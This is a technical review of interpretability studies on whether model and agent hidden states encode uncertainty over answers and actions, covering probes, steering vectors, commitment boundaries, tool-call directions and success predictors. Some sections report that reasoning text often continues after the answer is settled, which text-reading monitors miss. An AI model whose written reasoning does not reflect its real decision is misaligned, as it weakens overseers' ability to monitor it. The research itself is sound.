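*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) ran Forking Paths Analysis on ten AQuA questions answered by Llama-3.2 3B, a small open-weight model. The paper trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution, meaning the probability of each answer, at each token of a base path from the hidden state at one layer. It fitted the probes on some tokens and tested them on others.

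They scored the predictions by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the measured distribution o with the predicted distribution ô:

KL = Σ o(a) ln(o(a) / ô(a))

A perfect prediction scores zero.

| Basis of the prediction | KL loss |
|---|---|
| Llama's hidden states, layer 8 | 0.11 |
| Hidden states of Gemma-2 2B on the same text, layer 8 | 0.19 |
| The most common answer, with certainty | 0.85 |
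| Equal probabilities for all answers | 1.53 |

For scale, suppose two answers are equally likely. With natural logarithms, a probe that predicts 72% and 28% has a loss of about 0.11, and one that predicts 78% and 22% has a loss of about 0.19. Both losses are well below those of the two simple baselines, but these baselines are easy to beat. A prediction that puts all the probability on one answer has a high loss whenever another answer has a real chance.

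The comparison with Gemma matters more, because a probe could predict Llama's outcomes from what the text implies, without picking up anything about Llama itself. If Llama has just written that it will calculate a loss, for example, any competent reader would expect the answer to contain the word "loss". Gemma, a different model of similar size, processed the same text but did not write it, so its hidden states contain information about the passage but not about what Llama in particular tends to do next. Only the gap between 0.19 and 0.11 is therefore evidence of information specific to Llama.

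By this measure, most of the probe's success comes from the text. Replacing the most-common-answer baseline with Gemma's states lowers the loss by 0.66, and switching to Llama's states lowers it by another 0.08. About nine-tenths of the improvement is therefore available from a different model processing the same text. The remaining tenth may reflect information specific to Llama. In later layers, the loss stays low for Llama's states and rises for Gemma's, as we would expect if each model's later layers increasingly represent its own continuation of the text.

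But Gemma-2 2B is also the smaller of the two models and may be worse at algebra. If so, its states would contain less information about the passage, which would explain part of the gap. Replacing Gemma with a model much stronger than Llama would test this. If Llama's own states still gave the better prediction, it would be hard to attribute the gap to ability in algebra.

Another weakness is that the probe was tested on held-out tokens from the passages it was trained on. Neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states and usually almost the same outcome distribution, so a probe can do well on a held-out token by copying what it learned from the tokens on either side. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes reasoning traces for a different property, avoids this by keeping all the states from one question on the same side of the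 train/test split. Gemma's probe could copy from neighbours too, so this weakness affects the gap between the two models less than the low loss itself. But explicit encoding requires one readout to work across contexts, which a test within passages can't establish.

A successful probe doesn't show why the alternatives are decodable. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the hidden state may encode relations in the problem from which the alternatives follow, the model may have worked out where each alternative leads, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the alternatives. A linear probe has little capacity for reconstruction, but it can't distinguish between the first two explanations. The choice of outcome also limits the claim about agents, because picking option B in an algebra test doesn't affect an environment or produce feedback.

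### Steering before and after a fork

Zur and colleagues also tested whether a model is easier to steer while its answer is still uncertain. For a chosen answer, they collected 500 responses that ended in it and 500 that didn't, and subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first to get a steering vector. They then had the model write ten continuations from each token of the base path, with the vector added. They measured success as the share of continuations that reached the chosen answer, minus the probability of reaching it without steering.

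In the paper's main example, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and Llama has to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25.00, so the right answer is a 3% profit. Llama found the cost correctly, but at token 114 it wrote that it would calculate the "loss", and it ended with a 3% loss. Up to that token, the outcome distribution still gave the right answer some probability, and steering towards it often worked. After the token, both the probability of the right answer and the success rate of steering fell to nearly zero.

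Across the tokens of this example, the correlation between steering success and the right answer's probability was 0.57, with both on logarithmic scales. The average correlation over four examples was 0.64. The researchers chose questions on which Llama was undecided, where its most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten trial runs. Each success rate was calculated from ten continuations, so the individual values are coarse.

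The researchers interpret this as a link between steerability and uncertainty, but the correlation uses the probability of one particular answer. That probability is a proxy for uncertainty only when other answers are also plausible. At 95%, the outcome would be nearly settled, and steering could raise the probability by at most 5 percentage points.

Steering may also fail after the fork because the word "loss" is then part of the text, and every later token can attend to it. The steering vector has to work against this written commitment, whether or not the model internally represents how open the question is. EAST had less of this problem within a round because it began steering before the agent had written any of its new thought.

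### Decoding an agent's next move

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is similar to the work on reasoning traces, but studies an agent, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moves through small mazes. The model saw the whole maze as text and chose one move at a time: up, down, left or right. The researchers took hidden states just before the model began to reason and again just before it named its move, and trained decoders on them to predict the next ten moves.

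The smallest decoder predicted the next move correctly 45.5% of the time before reasoning and 50.6% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. A two-layer decoder scored 41.5% before reasoning and 66.5% after it. A four-layer decoder wasn't consistently better, which is evidence against the decoders solving the mazes themselves. All the decoders were small transformers that combined the states of three tokens, so these results show that the next move can be decoded but don't test whether it is explicitly encoded.

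The 45.5% accuracy before reasoning may not reflect a choice of move. If the goal is up and to the right, a decoder with only that information can rule out down and left and guess between up and right, which gives about 50% accuracy in an open maze. In separate tests, the researchers could decode the approximate positions of both the agent and the goal from the hidden states before reasoning. So 45.5% is about what we would expect if the model had represented where the goal was but hadn't yet chosen a move.

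The accuracy after reasoning has the opposite problem, because the move is practically fixed by then. Arghal and colleagues note that the model gives the action it is about to name a probability close to 1. The best decoder still mispredicts a third of moves, so its errors mostly reflect its own limits and are weak evidence of how undecided the agent is.

Decoding a model's next action is different from decoding its uncertainty about that action. For example, "up" might be the most likely move in two mazes, with a probability of 99% in the first and 40% in the second. A decoder that always names the most likely move outputs "up" for both, so its output doesn't show whether the model was nearly certain or unsure.

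The decoder's own probabilities don't solve the problem, because they mix the agent's uncertainty with the decoder's. The decoder may give two moves 50% each because the agent is equally likely to choose either, or because the agent is certain and the decoder can't identify its choice. To separate these cases, we would have to sample the agent many times from the same prompt and compare the decoder's output with the measured action distribution. For answers, Zur and colleagues used this kind of target by training their probe on full outcome distributions. Arghal and colleagues measured action entropy from behaviour and found that it rises with maze size and the number of walls, but they trained their decoders on the moves the agent actually made.

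### Can a probe find the answer before it appears in the text?

If hidden states contain information beyond the text, they might encode a definite answer before the text shows one. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The questions came from MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that require several steps of reasoning.

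At many points along each reasoning trace, they predicted the model's eventual answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the hidden states so far. They used forced answering, cutting the reasoning short and making the model choose an option immediately. They also had a separate language model, the monitor, read the text so far and judge which option, if any, it pointed to.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from early in the trace, long before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy over the trace differed by 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227. In one MMLU trace, the probe assigned one answer more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 then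 worked through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence didn't change.

The monitor controls for what the text reveals, but less strictly than Gemma did in the Llama experiment, because it was told not to solve the question. A probe on another strong model's hidden states would not have that restriction. On an easy question, it might find the correct answer and so predict DeepSeek-R1's choice, which is usually correct too. Some of the early accuracy on MMLU could therefore reflect knowledge that most capable models share. Forced answering strengthens the evidence because DeepSeek-R1 itself gives the answer when interrupted.

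An attention probe reached 88% accuracy in predicting DeepSeek-R1's final MMLU answer, while a linear probe on one token's hidden state reached 32%, barely above the 28% of a control trained on random labels. The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token so far and combines their hidden states to predict the answer. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't keep its current answer in the hidden state of every token.

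This casts doubt on how far the Llama result generalises. In that work, a linear probe on single tokens worked well, but only on tokens from passages used to train it. Boppana and colleagues tested the same basic kind of probe on new questions, and it almost completely failed. The models and tasks also differ, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, at this scale, the final answer doesn't meet the standard for explicit encoding at an arbitrary token. The model may nevertheless be able to access it easily, since its attention blocks also combine information from many tokens.

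The attention probe's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. Stopping DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU once the probe was 95% confident cut token use by 68% while keeping 97% of the original performance. But a probe can be calibrated on average without identifying which individual cases are uncertain. For example, a forecaster who always quotes the base rate is calibrated but gives every case the same probability.

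Boppana and colleagues provide some evidence that the probe's confidence tracks something in the model. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. In those traces, the model changed course, such as by backtracking or reconsidering, 0.020 times per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. Within a trace, however, they found no consistent pattern in whether the probe's confidence shifted before or after the model wrote that it was reconsidering.

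Early decoding also depends on the task. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu et al., 2026) trained probes across 12 tasks, including one where the model must determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times. In a model trained for these tasks, the probe gave the right final answer about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, until the model was one digit from the end, when its accuracy jumped to 97%. On knowledge questions, the probe found a rough signal at the start, but it was less accurate than having the model answer without reasoning.

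The counting task shows that an outcome can be fixed before it can be decoded from the hidden states. If a model always counts correctly, every resampled continuation ends in the same answer, so the outcome distribution has zero entropy from the first token. But the model hasn't computed the answer at that point, so a probe limited to what it has computed so far couldn't find it. A hidden state could in principle indicate that the outcome is certain without indicating what it is.

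### The moment an answer settles

The commitment point is the earliest point in a reasoning trace after which the preferred action, or here the preferred answer, no longer changes. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for a closely related point in the reasoning of three open-weight models on mathematics, logic and science problems. They cut the traces off after each sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence in it. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary.

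In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, confidence usually rose abruptly, with the largest rise typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens in many of Gemma 4's traces, compared with 43–68% in GPT-OSS-20B's. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. Words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so hesitant wording is a poor guide to whether a model is still deciding.

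These figures come from selected traces. The researchers excluded questions that the model could answer without reasoning, and traces in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 percentage points. Confidence therefore rose by at least 50 points in every remaining trace, though the rise could have been spread over many sentences.

They also altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, shifting each chosen number by up to 5. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of its numbers, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole trace and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it did so in 95%. When they changed half the numbers instead, these rates fell to 27% and 72%.

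The comparison is somewhat biased toward their conclusion because in the second condition the original reasoning remained intact and the model could return to it, while in the first there was no later text that might have corrected the errors. If altering the later text can change more than a quarter of the answers, that text has some influence.

Scalena and colleagues then trained a probe to sort sentences into three stages: no confident answer yet, a confident answer that the model will later abandon, and the final answer. These stages are more relevant to uncertainty than the answer itself, because telling the second from the third requires predicting whether the model's current answer will last.

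On new MATH-500 questions, the probe for GPT-OSS-20B detected the boundary at the right sentence or within the next two in 92% of traces, and fired too early in 6%. In about 40% of MATH-500 traces, the model gives at least one confident answer that it later drops, so the probe can't simply have responded to the first confident answer. The probe fired only after classifying two sentences in a row as final, which gave it some protection against brief mistakes. Its detection rate on the other three benchmarks ranged from 69% to 97% without retraining.

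That transfer across tasks goes beyond anything in the Llama experiment. However, the paper goes too far in calling the stages linearly decodable, because the probe combines several sentences and includes a nonlinear step. The researchers also didn't compare it with a probe on another model's hidden states. In a trace, the model often states its result and then starts checking it, and a different model reading the same text might recognise that pattern just as well.

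Forcing an answer also changes the situation being measured. A model that gives an answer when interrupted might have kept deliberating if left alone. Because the researchers always took the most likely answer, they could also miss shifts in probability that didn't change which answer was most likely. They didn't test agents that use tools, and they warn that the boundary may take a different form in those agents or not exist. A maths problem gives the model all its information at the start, whereas the result of a tool call can reopen a choice that had seemed settled.

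## What do the hidden states of tool-using agents reveal?

An agent with a calculator may call it every time it has to add 20 and 20, even though it could easily do the sum itself. The probability of the call is then 100%, the agent has no need for the tool, and the chance of a right answer is close to 100%. Action entropy depends only on the probability of the call, so it is zero here. Researchers have looked for the probability of a call, the need for it and the chance of success in the hidden states of agents that search the web, query databases and run code. They often describe what they find as something the agent "knows". Most of these signals concern the need for a tool or the chance of success, which can vary widely while the agent's choice stays the same.

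### Needing a tool and calling one

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, probed for whether a model needs a tool to complete a task. They built 18 environments with tasks such as arithmetic, looking up facts and tracing code, at three levels of difficulty. They had the model answer each task without tools, then labelled the tool unnecessary if the answer was right and necessary if it was wrong. The label therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and it may not match whether the model chooses to call a tool when it has one.

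Sun and colleagues' probe was a logistic regression on the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, concatenated across all layers. They trained it on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 new tasks from the same environments. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen task that needs a tool gets a higher score than a randomly chosen task that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on six models, including 0.948 on Qwen3-4B, where a probe on the middle layer alone still scored 0.916. Within these environments, the need for a tool is therefore linearly decodable before the model writes anything.

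The agents' tool calls only loosely matched their need for a tool. With the default prompt, Qwen3-4B made 0.94 tool calls per task, although it could solve about half the tasks without tools. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. An agent that calls a tool on nearly every task has almost no action entropy, however much its need for the tool varies. A probe could therefore separate necessary calls from unnecessary ones perfectly without indicating how uncertain the agent was about its action.

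Sun and colleagues then used the probe to control the agent. If its score fell below a threshold, they started the model's response with a sentence saying that it could solve the task directly. Otherwise the response started with a sentence saying that it needed a tool. On Qwen3-4B they also tried three other signals in place of the probe. Verbalized confidence is the model's own rating, from 0 to 100, of how confident it is of answering without tools. Self-ask is the probability that it answers "No" when asked whether it can do so. First-token likelihood is the probability that its response opens with a tool call. The settings below led to roughly similar numbers of calls:

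| Signal | Accuracy | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 84.8% | 0.456 |
| Verbalized confidence | 82.4% | 0.519 |
| Self-ask | 81.4% | 0.497 |
| First-token likelihood | 78.4% | 0.449 |

With about 0.76 calls per task, the probe led first-token likelihood by a similar margin, 90.4% to 85.6%. Some of this lead may come from labels, since the probe was trained on 900 labelled examples and the other signals had no training. Sun and colleagues also leave open whether the probe partly responds to visible signs of difficulty, such as very large numbers.

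The last row is the most informative about uncertainty over actions. First-token likelihood is the only one of the four signals that measures the model's choice itself, and it was the worst predictor of when a tool was worth calling. We would expect this from models that tend to call tools whether or not they need them. The probe's high scores are therefore evidence about whether a tool is needed, not about the model's choice to call one.

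### A direction for the choice itself

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between calling a tool and replying in text in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* Their main model, Qwen3-8B, opens every tool call with a special marker token, so the first token of its response determines whether it calls a tool. They wrote pairs of coding prompts that differed in a single verb. The model called a file-writing tool when asked to "write" a function, but replied in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. They kept only pairs where the verb changed the model's choice, using 300 for the analysis and another 200 for testing.

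They located the choice by activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one prompt into the same place in the model's run on another. At the last token of the prompt in layer 24, copying the state from the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt produced a tool call in every test pair. The tool-call vector μ is the average difference between the two states at that place:

μ = (1/300) Σ_i (h_i,call − h_i,text)

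To test for sufficiency, the researchers added μ to the hidden state on prompts with verbs like "discuss". The average score of the call marker rose from 25.11 to 32.50. To test for necessity, they subtracted μ on prompts with verbs like "write", and the score fell from 32.28 to 24.80. They divided each change by the ordinary gap between the two kinds of prompt, which is 32.28 − 25.11 = 7.17:

sufficiency = (32.50 − 25.11) / 7.17 = 1.03

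necessity = (32.28 − 24.80) / 7.17 = 1.04

A value of 1 means that the vector has the same effect on the score as changing the verb. Every test prompt flipped in both directions. "Necessity" is a strong word for the second result. Subtracting μ pushes the state towards a text reply, so the result shows that this push prevents a call, but not that the model has no other way to arrive at one.

The vector also worked on prompts very different from those used to produce it. In customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 available tools, adding it turned 70% of text replies into tool calls, and subtracting it stopped 37% of calls. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of the choices. Similar vectors for six other models had effects of varying strength.

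Gong and colleagues found that tool calling is closer to a default that verbs like "discuss" suppress than a behavior that verbs like "write" switch on. The average probability of a call was 85% with neutral verbs such as "handle" or "consider", compared with 0.4% with "discuss" and similar verbs. The default comes largely from the fixed instructions around the request. When the researchers deleted the template that shows how to format a call, the probability fell below one in a million. The default also requires a task, since an empty message or an unrelated question never made a call the most likely way for the response to begin.

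They then split the output of the feed-forward blocks in layers 20 to 23 into features, each of which adds a fixed direction to the hidden state when active. Features more active on "discuss" prompts contributed about twice as much to the gap between the two kinds of prompt as features more active on "write" prompts. Silencing five suppressing features raised the call rate on "discuss" prompts from 3% to 25.5%, while silencing randomly chosen suppressing features from the same layers resulted in a rate of 2.5%. A default like this would help explain why the models tested by Sun and colleagues called tools so freely.

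### A gauge of uncertainty or a switch?

The tool-call vector runs from a near-certain text reply to a near-certain tool call. In a separate set of 300 tasks, the probability of a call averaged 99.9% with verbs like "write" and 0.8% with verbs like "discuss". A single prompt with either probability would have an action entropy below 0.05 nats. EAST's vector came from differences in entropy, so it was at least designed to run from low to high uncertainty.

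Like the hypothetical "try the other button" direction in the EAST game, the tool-call vector should make entropy rise and then fall. As an illustration, suppose the log-odds of a call (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of a text reply) rise evenly from −5 at one end to 7 at the other:

| Position along the vector | Log-odds of a call | Probability of a call | Action entropy (nats) |
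|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −5 | 0.7% | 0.04 |
| One quarter | −2 | 12% | 0.37 |
| Halfway | 1 | 73% | 0.58 |
| Three quarters | 4 | 98% | 0.09 |
| End | 7 | 99.9% | 0.01 |

A linear readout of this position could recover the log-odds exactly, but it would predict entropy badly because entropy is low at both ends. Computing the entropy requires the distance from the point where a tool call and a text reply are equally likely, and that distance is a simple nonlinear function of the position. By the strict standard, such a coordinate explicitly encodes which action the agent leans toward, but not its uncertainty.

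Some of Gong and colleagues' results suggest that the position along the vector is graded. They subtracted the vector at normal strength and at 1.5 times that strength on requests that implied a need for a tool without explicitly telling the model to act. The increase in strength raised the share of calls stopped from 93% to 100% for Qwen3-8B and from 36% to 89% for Granite-3.3-8B, although a random vector at the higher strength also stopped 28% of Granite's calls. Silencing the five suppressing features moved the hidden state only about 9% of the way from the text side to the call side, but 22.5% of the prompts flipped from text to a call. The simplest explanation is that prompts start at different distances from the threshold for making a call, and a small shift flips only the nearest ones.

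However, all of these figures count changes in the most likely first token, so a rise in the probability of a tool call from 49% to 51% counts as a flip, while a rise from 1% to 49% doesn't. The counts can't show whether individual choices pass through a long stretch of indecision or switch abruptly.

The model seems to be fairly decided on most tasks, even when the prompt uses a neutral verb that doesn't push it either way. On the same 300 tasks, a call was the most likely opening for 86.7% of neutral prompts, and the average probability of a call across all neutral prompts was 85.5%. Where a call wasn't the most likely opening, its probability was at most 50%. The prompts where it was the most likely opening must therefore have had an average call probability of at least 91%.

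So the vector probably carries a graded push towards a choice that is usually nearly all-or-nothing, but the tests at two strengths aren't enough to confirm this. Researchers could add a tenth of the vector at a time and plot the probability of a call. They could also leave the hidden states alone, measure where each prompt falls along the vector, and check whether the prompts near the point where the agent switches between calling and not calling are the ones with high action entropy. The vector covers only whether the agent calls a tool, and an agent can be certain to run a search while still undecided about what to search for.

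### Predicting whether the agent will succeed

A coding agent can also be certain of its next command and be wrong. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tried to predict success from the hidden states of three coding models. The agents had up to ten turns to complete a task in a Bash shell, an SQL database or a Python interpreter. Programmatic tests checked whether they had succeeded.

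The models always generated their most likely token, so apart from technical noise, a repeated run would have produced the same actions. Action entropy under this sampling method was therefore zero, yet success rates ranged from 22.5% to 71.3%, depending on the model and task. The predictors were not picking up variation in what the agent would do from one run to the next.

The paper compares two methods that use hidden states. Latent Trajectory Dynamics (LTD) measures how far and how steadily the hidden state moves between points in the run, such as the end of a thought, the end of an action and the feedback that follows. It condenses these movements into 28 numbers and feeds them to a logistic predictor. The Action Representation Probe (ARP) takes the final-layer state at the end of each action except the one that submits the solution. It averages these states over the run, reduces the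 average to 64 dimensions and applies a logistic probe.

Both baselines use only token probabilities. One is the average probability of the tokens the agent generated, rescaled to predict success. The other, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), is an existing method that uses 48 features of how token probabilities change over a run. The AUROC scores were:

| Model and task | Average token probability | HTC | LTD | ARP |
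|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Bash | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen 14B, SQL | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 7B, Bash | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B, SQL | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen 7B, Python | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
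| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

The average token probability was often no better than guessing. ARP beat HTC in eight of the nine settings, sometimes by a wide margin, but LTD beat it in only five. The paper's conclusion that both internal methods consistently outperform the baselines is therefore too strong for LTD. One of the two internal methods scored highest in every setting, but counting the better of the two gives the internal approach an extra chance to win each time.

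ARP is also limited in what it can show about decisions because it reads each state at the last token of an action, when the agent has already written the command. Each state also reflects everything earlier in the run, including error messages and query results. An agent that has just received its fourth error is likely to fail, and a program that read only the text could predict that too. The baselines had no access to the text, so the comparison can't distinguish the agent's own assessment from signs of trouble in the text. Mammen and colleagues suggest using ARP to catch failures before a command runs, but the scores above come from states averaged over the whole run.

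### Spread across repeated runs

Two studies of web search and question answering come closer to measuring action entropy, because they run the agent many times on each question.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that uncertainty is lost when one component of an agent system passes its output to the next. One agent may be certain of a search query, while another may be split almost evenly between that query and a different one. If both choose the same query, the next component receives the same text, with nothing to show that one of the decisions was close. The paper calls this confidence laundering, because a fragile decision then looks like a firm one.

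One experiment tested whether an agent's hidden states preserve its uncertainty. Qwen-1.5B, a small model, answered HotpotQA questions by searching the web, with 20 complete runs sampled per question. The final answers were grouped by meaning, and the entropy over the groups, called semantic entropy, was computed with the same formula as action entropy. Each question was then labeled as high or low uncertainty according to a threshold on its semantic entropy. Linear and nonlinear probes both recovered the label from hidden states on held-out questions, and did better in later layers than earlier ones.

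In form, this label is closer to action entropy than the need for a tool or the chance of success, since it measures the spread of the model's own outputs. But it covers only final answers, while the paper's argument is mainly about earlier decisions, such as which search query to send. An agent might choose among five queries and reach the same answer with each, and the label would then be low even though the choice of query was uncertain. The probe also reads the hidden state after the search results have come back, when the query has already been chosen. The same 20 runs could have provided a label for the query, and a probe at the end of the original question could have been trained to predict it.

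In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) compared an agent's hidden states across runs on the same question. The agent, based on Llama-3.1-70B, ran ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions, searching, retrieving documents and then giving an answer. At each step, they measured the cosine similarity between hidden states from different runs, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They call high similarity representational commitment. Their main measure of behaviour was how much the number of steps varied between runs, relative to the average number of steps.

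At step 4, questions with more similar hidden states had less variable runs. The correlation was −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the differences in variability between questions. This result came from a scan of five steps and eleven layers, but it remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. At their strongest layers, the correlation was −0.36 for Phi-3 and −0.65 for Qwen-2.5-72B. For Llama, it reached −0.83 at step 3 on another set of questions.

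Much of the relationship arises because runs that retrieve the same documents have similar prompts, which lead to similar hidden states and similar behaviour. The overlap in retrieved text predicted variability better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta accounted for overlap in the full text, the hidden states had no significant relationship with variability. The original correlation also appeared only on the easy questions, where it was −0.57, compared with −0.02 on the hard ones.

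In a further experiment, the runs shared the same text up to step 3. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy raised the average similarity of the hidden states at step 4 from 0.922 to 0.995. It also made the runs somewhat more consistent than the standard agent's, but the difference was not significant. Neutral filler of the same length raised the similarity to 0.979, but the runs became slightly more variable. Hidden states can therefore become more alike simply because the prompts share more text.

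Similarity also doesn't distinguish sound commitments from mistaken ones. It averaged 0.903 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 on questions where it usually gave the same wrong answer, and the difference was not significant. To call a commitment premature, we would also need to know that the agent had settled before seeing evidence that should have changed its course, and the experiments didn't measure this.

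Mehta and Datta also built a monitor that predicts from the first four steps whether a question's runs will be stable. With three runs per question, it reached an AUROC of 0.81 on an easier version of the test that keeps only the most and least variable fifths of the questions. When they split all the questions at the median instead, the same kind of features reached only 0.73 for Llama, even with ten runs per question.

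The monitor measures the similarity between hidden states from several runs, so these results don't show that the agent represents its own consistency. An agent in the middle of a task has access only to its current run. To test whether it encodes uncertainty over its actions, researchers would have to predict the spread of its possible next actions from that run's hidden state alone.

### Do probes carry over to agents' actions?

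Few researchers have tested whether one readout works across contexts in agents. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) surveyed a core collection of 120 papers and found none that tested whether probes trained on factual questions can predict if an agent's actions are correct in long tasks with tools. They add that the lack of tests is not evidence that such transfer is impossible.

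The closest result comes from Sun and colleagues, who applied the probe trained on their own environments, unchanged, to six sets of search questions. Its AUROC for predicting whether a tool was needed fell from 0.948 on the original tasks to between 0.68 and 0.80. Probes trained on each set separately reached between 0.64 and 0.84, so the drop may be due as much to harder or noisier labels as to failed transfer. Some of the signal carries over, at least from one set of short tasks to another.

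Lin and colleagues show that accurate confidence at each step of a longer task doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the whole run. Suppose a task has two steps, each of which succeeds 90% of the time. The whole task succeeds 81% of the time if the failures are independent, 90% if the steps always fail together, and 80% if they never fail together. A probe could correctly give 90% for each step in all three cases, so those two probabilities alone wouldn't determine the chance of finishing the task.

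Even a probe that passed the test missing from the survey would predict correctness, which can be very different from uncertainty over actions. The coding agents, for example, repeated the same commands every time and still failed on many of their tasks.

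## Is the signal more than uncertainty about the next token?

A language model computes its next-token probabilities from its last hidden state, so some uncertainty must be recoverable from that state, even if the model has never been run as an agent. A probe for action uncertainty might therefore only recover those probabilities in another form, which would add nothing to what the model already outputs. This objection is hardest to answer when a single token determines the action, because much of the probe's success then follows from simple algebra.

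### What the last layer guarantees

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Write s for the rescaled state and γ_y for the vector of token y. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the standard formula for the next-token probabilities:

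P(y) = exp(s·γ_y) / Σ_v exp(s·γ_v)

Suppose the next token is the action, either "1" or "2". Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds:

ln [P(1) / P(2)] = s·(γ_1 − γ_2)

A linear probe on the last layer with weights γ_1 − γ_2 gives the exact log-odds between two tokens. A researcher could copy these weights from the model without training anything. Park and colleagues also proved a version for concepts that many word pairs share. If the vectors for "king" and "queen" differ in the same direction as those for "roi" and "reine", one direction gives the log-odds for both pairs, up to a scale that depends on the pair. So every language model explicitly encodes its preference between two one-token actions at the last layer.

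The output scores also contain nearly everything in the rescaled state. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, notes that a single linear projection turns the hidden state before an answer into the scores for the answer's first token. In Qwen3-1.7B, that projection turns 2,048 numbers into about 152,000 scores. Unless the projection matrix shrinks some directions almost to zero, you could calculate the rescaled state from the full set of scores.

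A small share of a model's output scores can contain a lot of information about its input. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked one-word questions, such as whether there was a blue sphere. The top two scores, for "Yes" and "No", mainly held information that affected the answer, such as how noisy the picture was. Linear probes on a larger set of top scores could also recover the sphere's size and material, which the question never mentioned. To show that a hidden state contains information beyond the output scores, researchers should therefore have to show that a probe on it beats a probe on those scores.

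The algebra guarantees a linear code for preference, but not for entropy, which is low when the log-odds strongly favour either button. Entropy is also low at both extremes along the tool-call vector that Gong and colleagues found. If an agent leans towards each button equally often and equally strongly, the best linear prediction of entropy from the log-odds is the same for every prompt.

A study in which the agent mostly leans one way can hide this. At log-odds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the entropy is 0.69, 0.58, 0.37, 0.19 and 0.09 nats, and its correlation with the log-odds is −0.99. A straight line fitted to those five points looks like an excellent entropy readout until the agent prefers the other button:

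| Log-odds | Action entropy | Prediction of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| −2 | 0.37 | 1.02 |
| −4 | 0.09 | 1.34 |

The last two predictions exceed the maximum entropy for two actions. A linear readout that worked whichever action the agent favored would be a nontrivial finding, even at the last layer, because the model doesn't need one to compute its output.

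The EAST vector is unlikely to reflect just a preference for one button. A coordinate for "prefers Button 1" rises as entropy falls in runs that settle on Button 1, but falls along with entropy in runs that settle on Button 2. EAST adds up the covariances from all the runs, so these contributions cancel if the agents settle on each button about equally often.

### One action, many tokens

Agents seldom act in a single token, so the entropy of the next token can be much higher or lower than the entropy of the action. Suppose an agent always presses Button 2, but is equally likely to write "Press 2", "Choose 2" or "Select 2". Its first-token entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, but its action entropy is zero. Another agent always writes "I will press Button" and then 1 or 2 with equal probability. Its first-token entropy is zero, but its action entropy is 0.69 nats.

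A standard identity connects the two quantities. Let C be the whole completion and A the action that the software extracts from it. Since C determines A:

H(A) = H(C) − H(C | A)

H(C) is the entropy of the completion, which equals the expected sum of the next-token entropies along the way. The entropy at the first token is only one term in that sum. H(C | A) is the variety in wording that remains once the action is known, so subtracting it from H(C) removes uncertainty that is only about wording. For the first agent, both terms are 1.10, so the difference is zero. For the second, H(C) is 0.69 and H(C | A) is zero, so the difference is 0.69.

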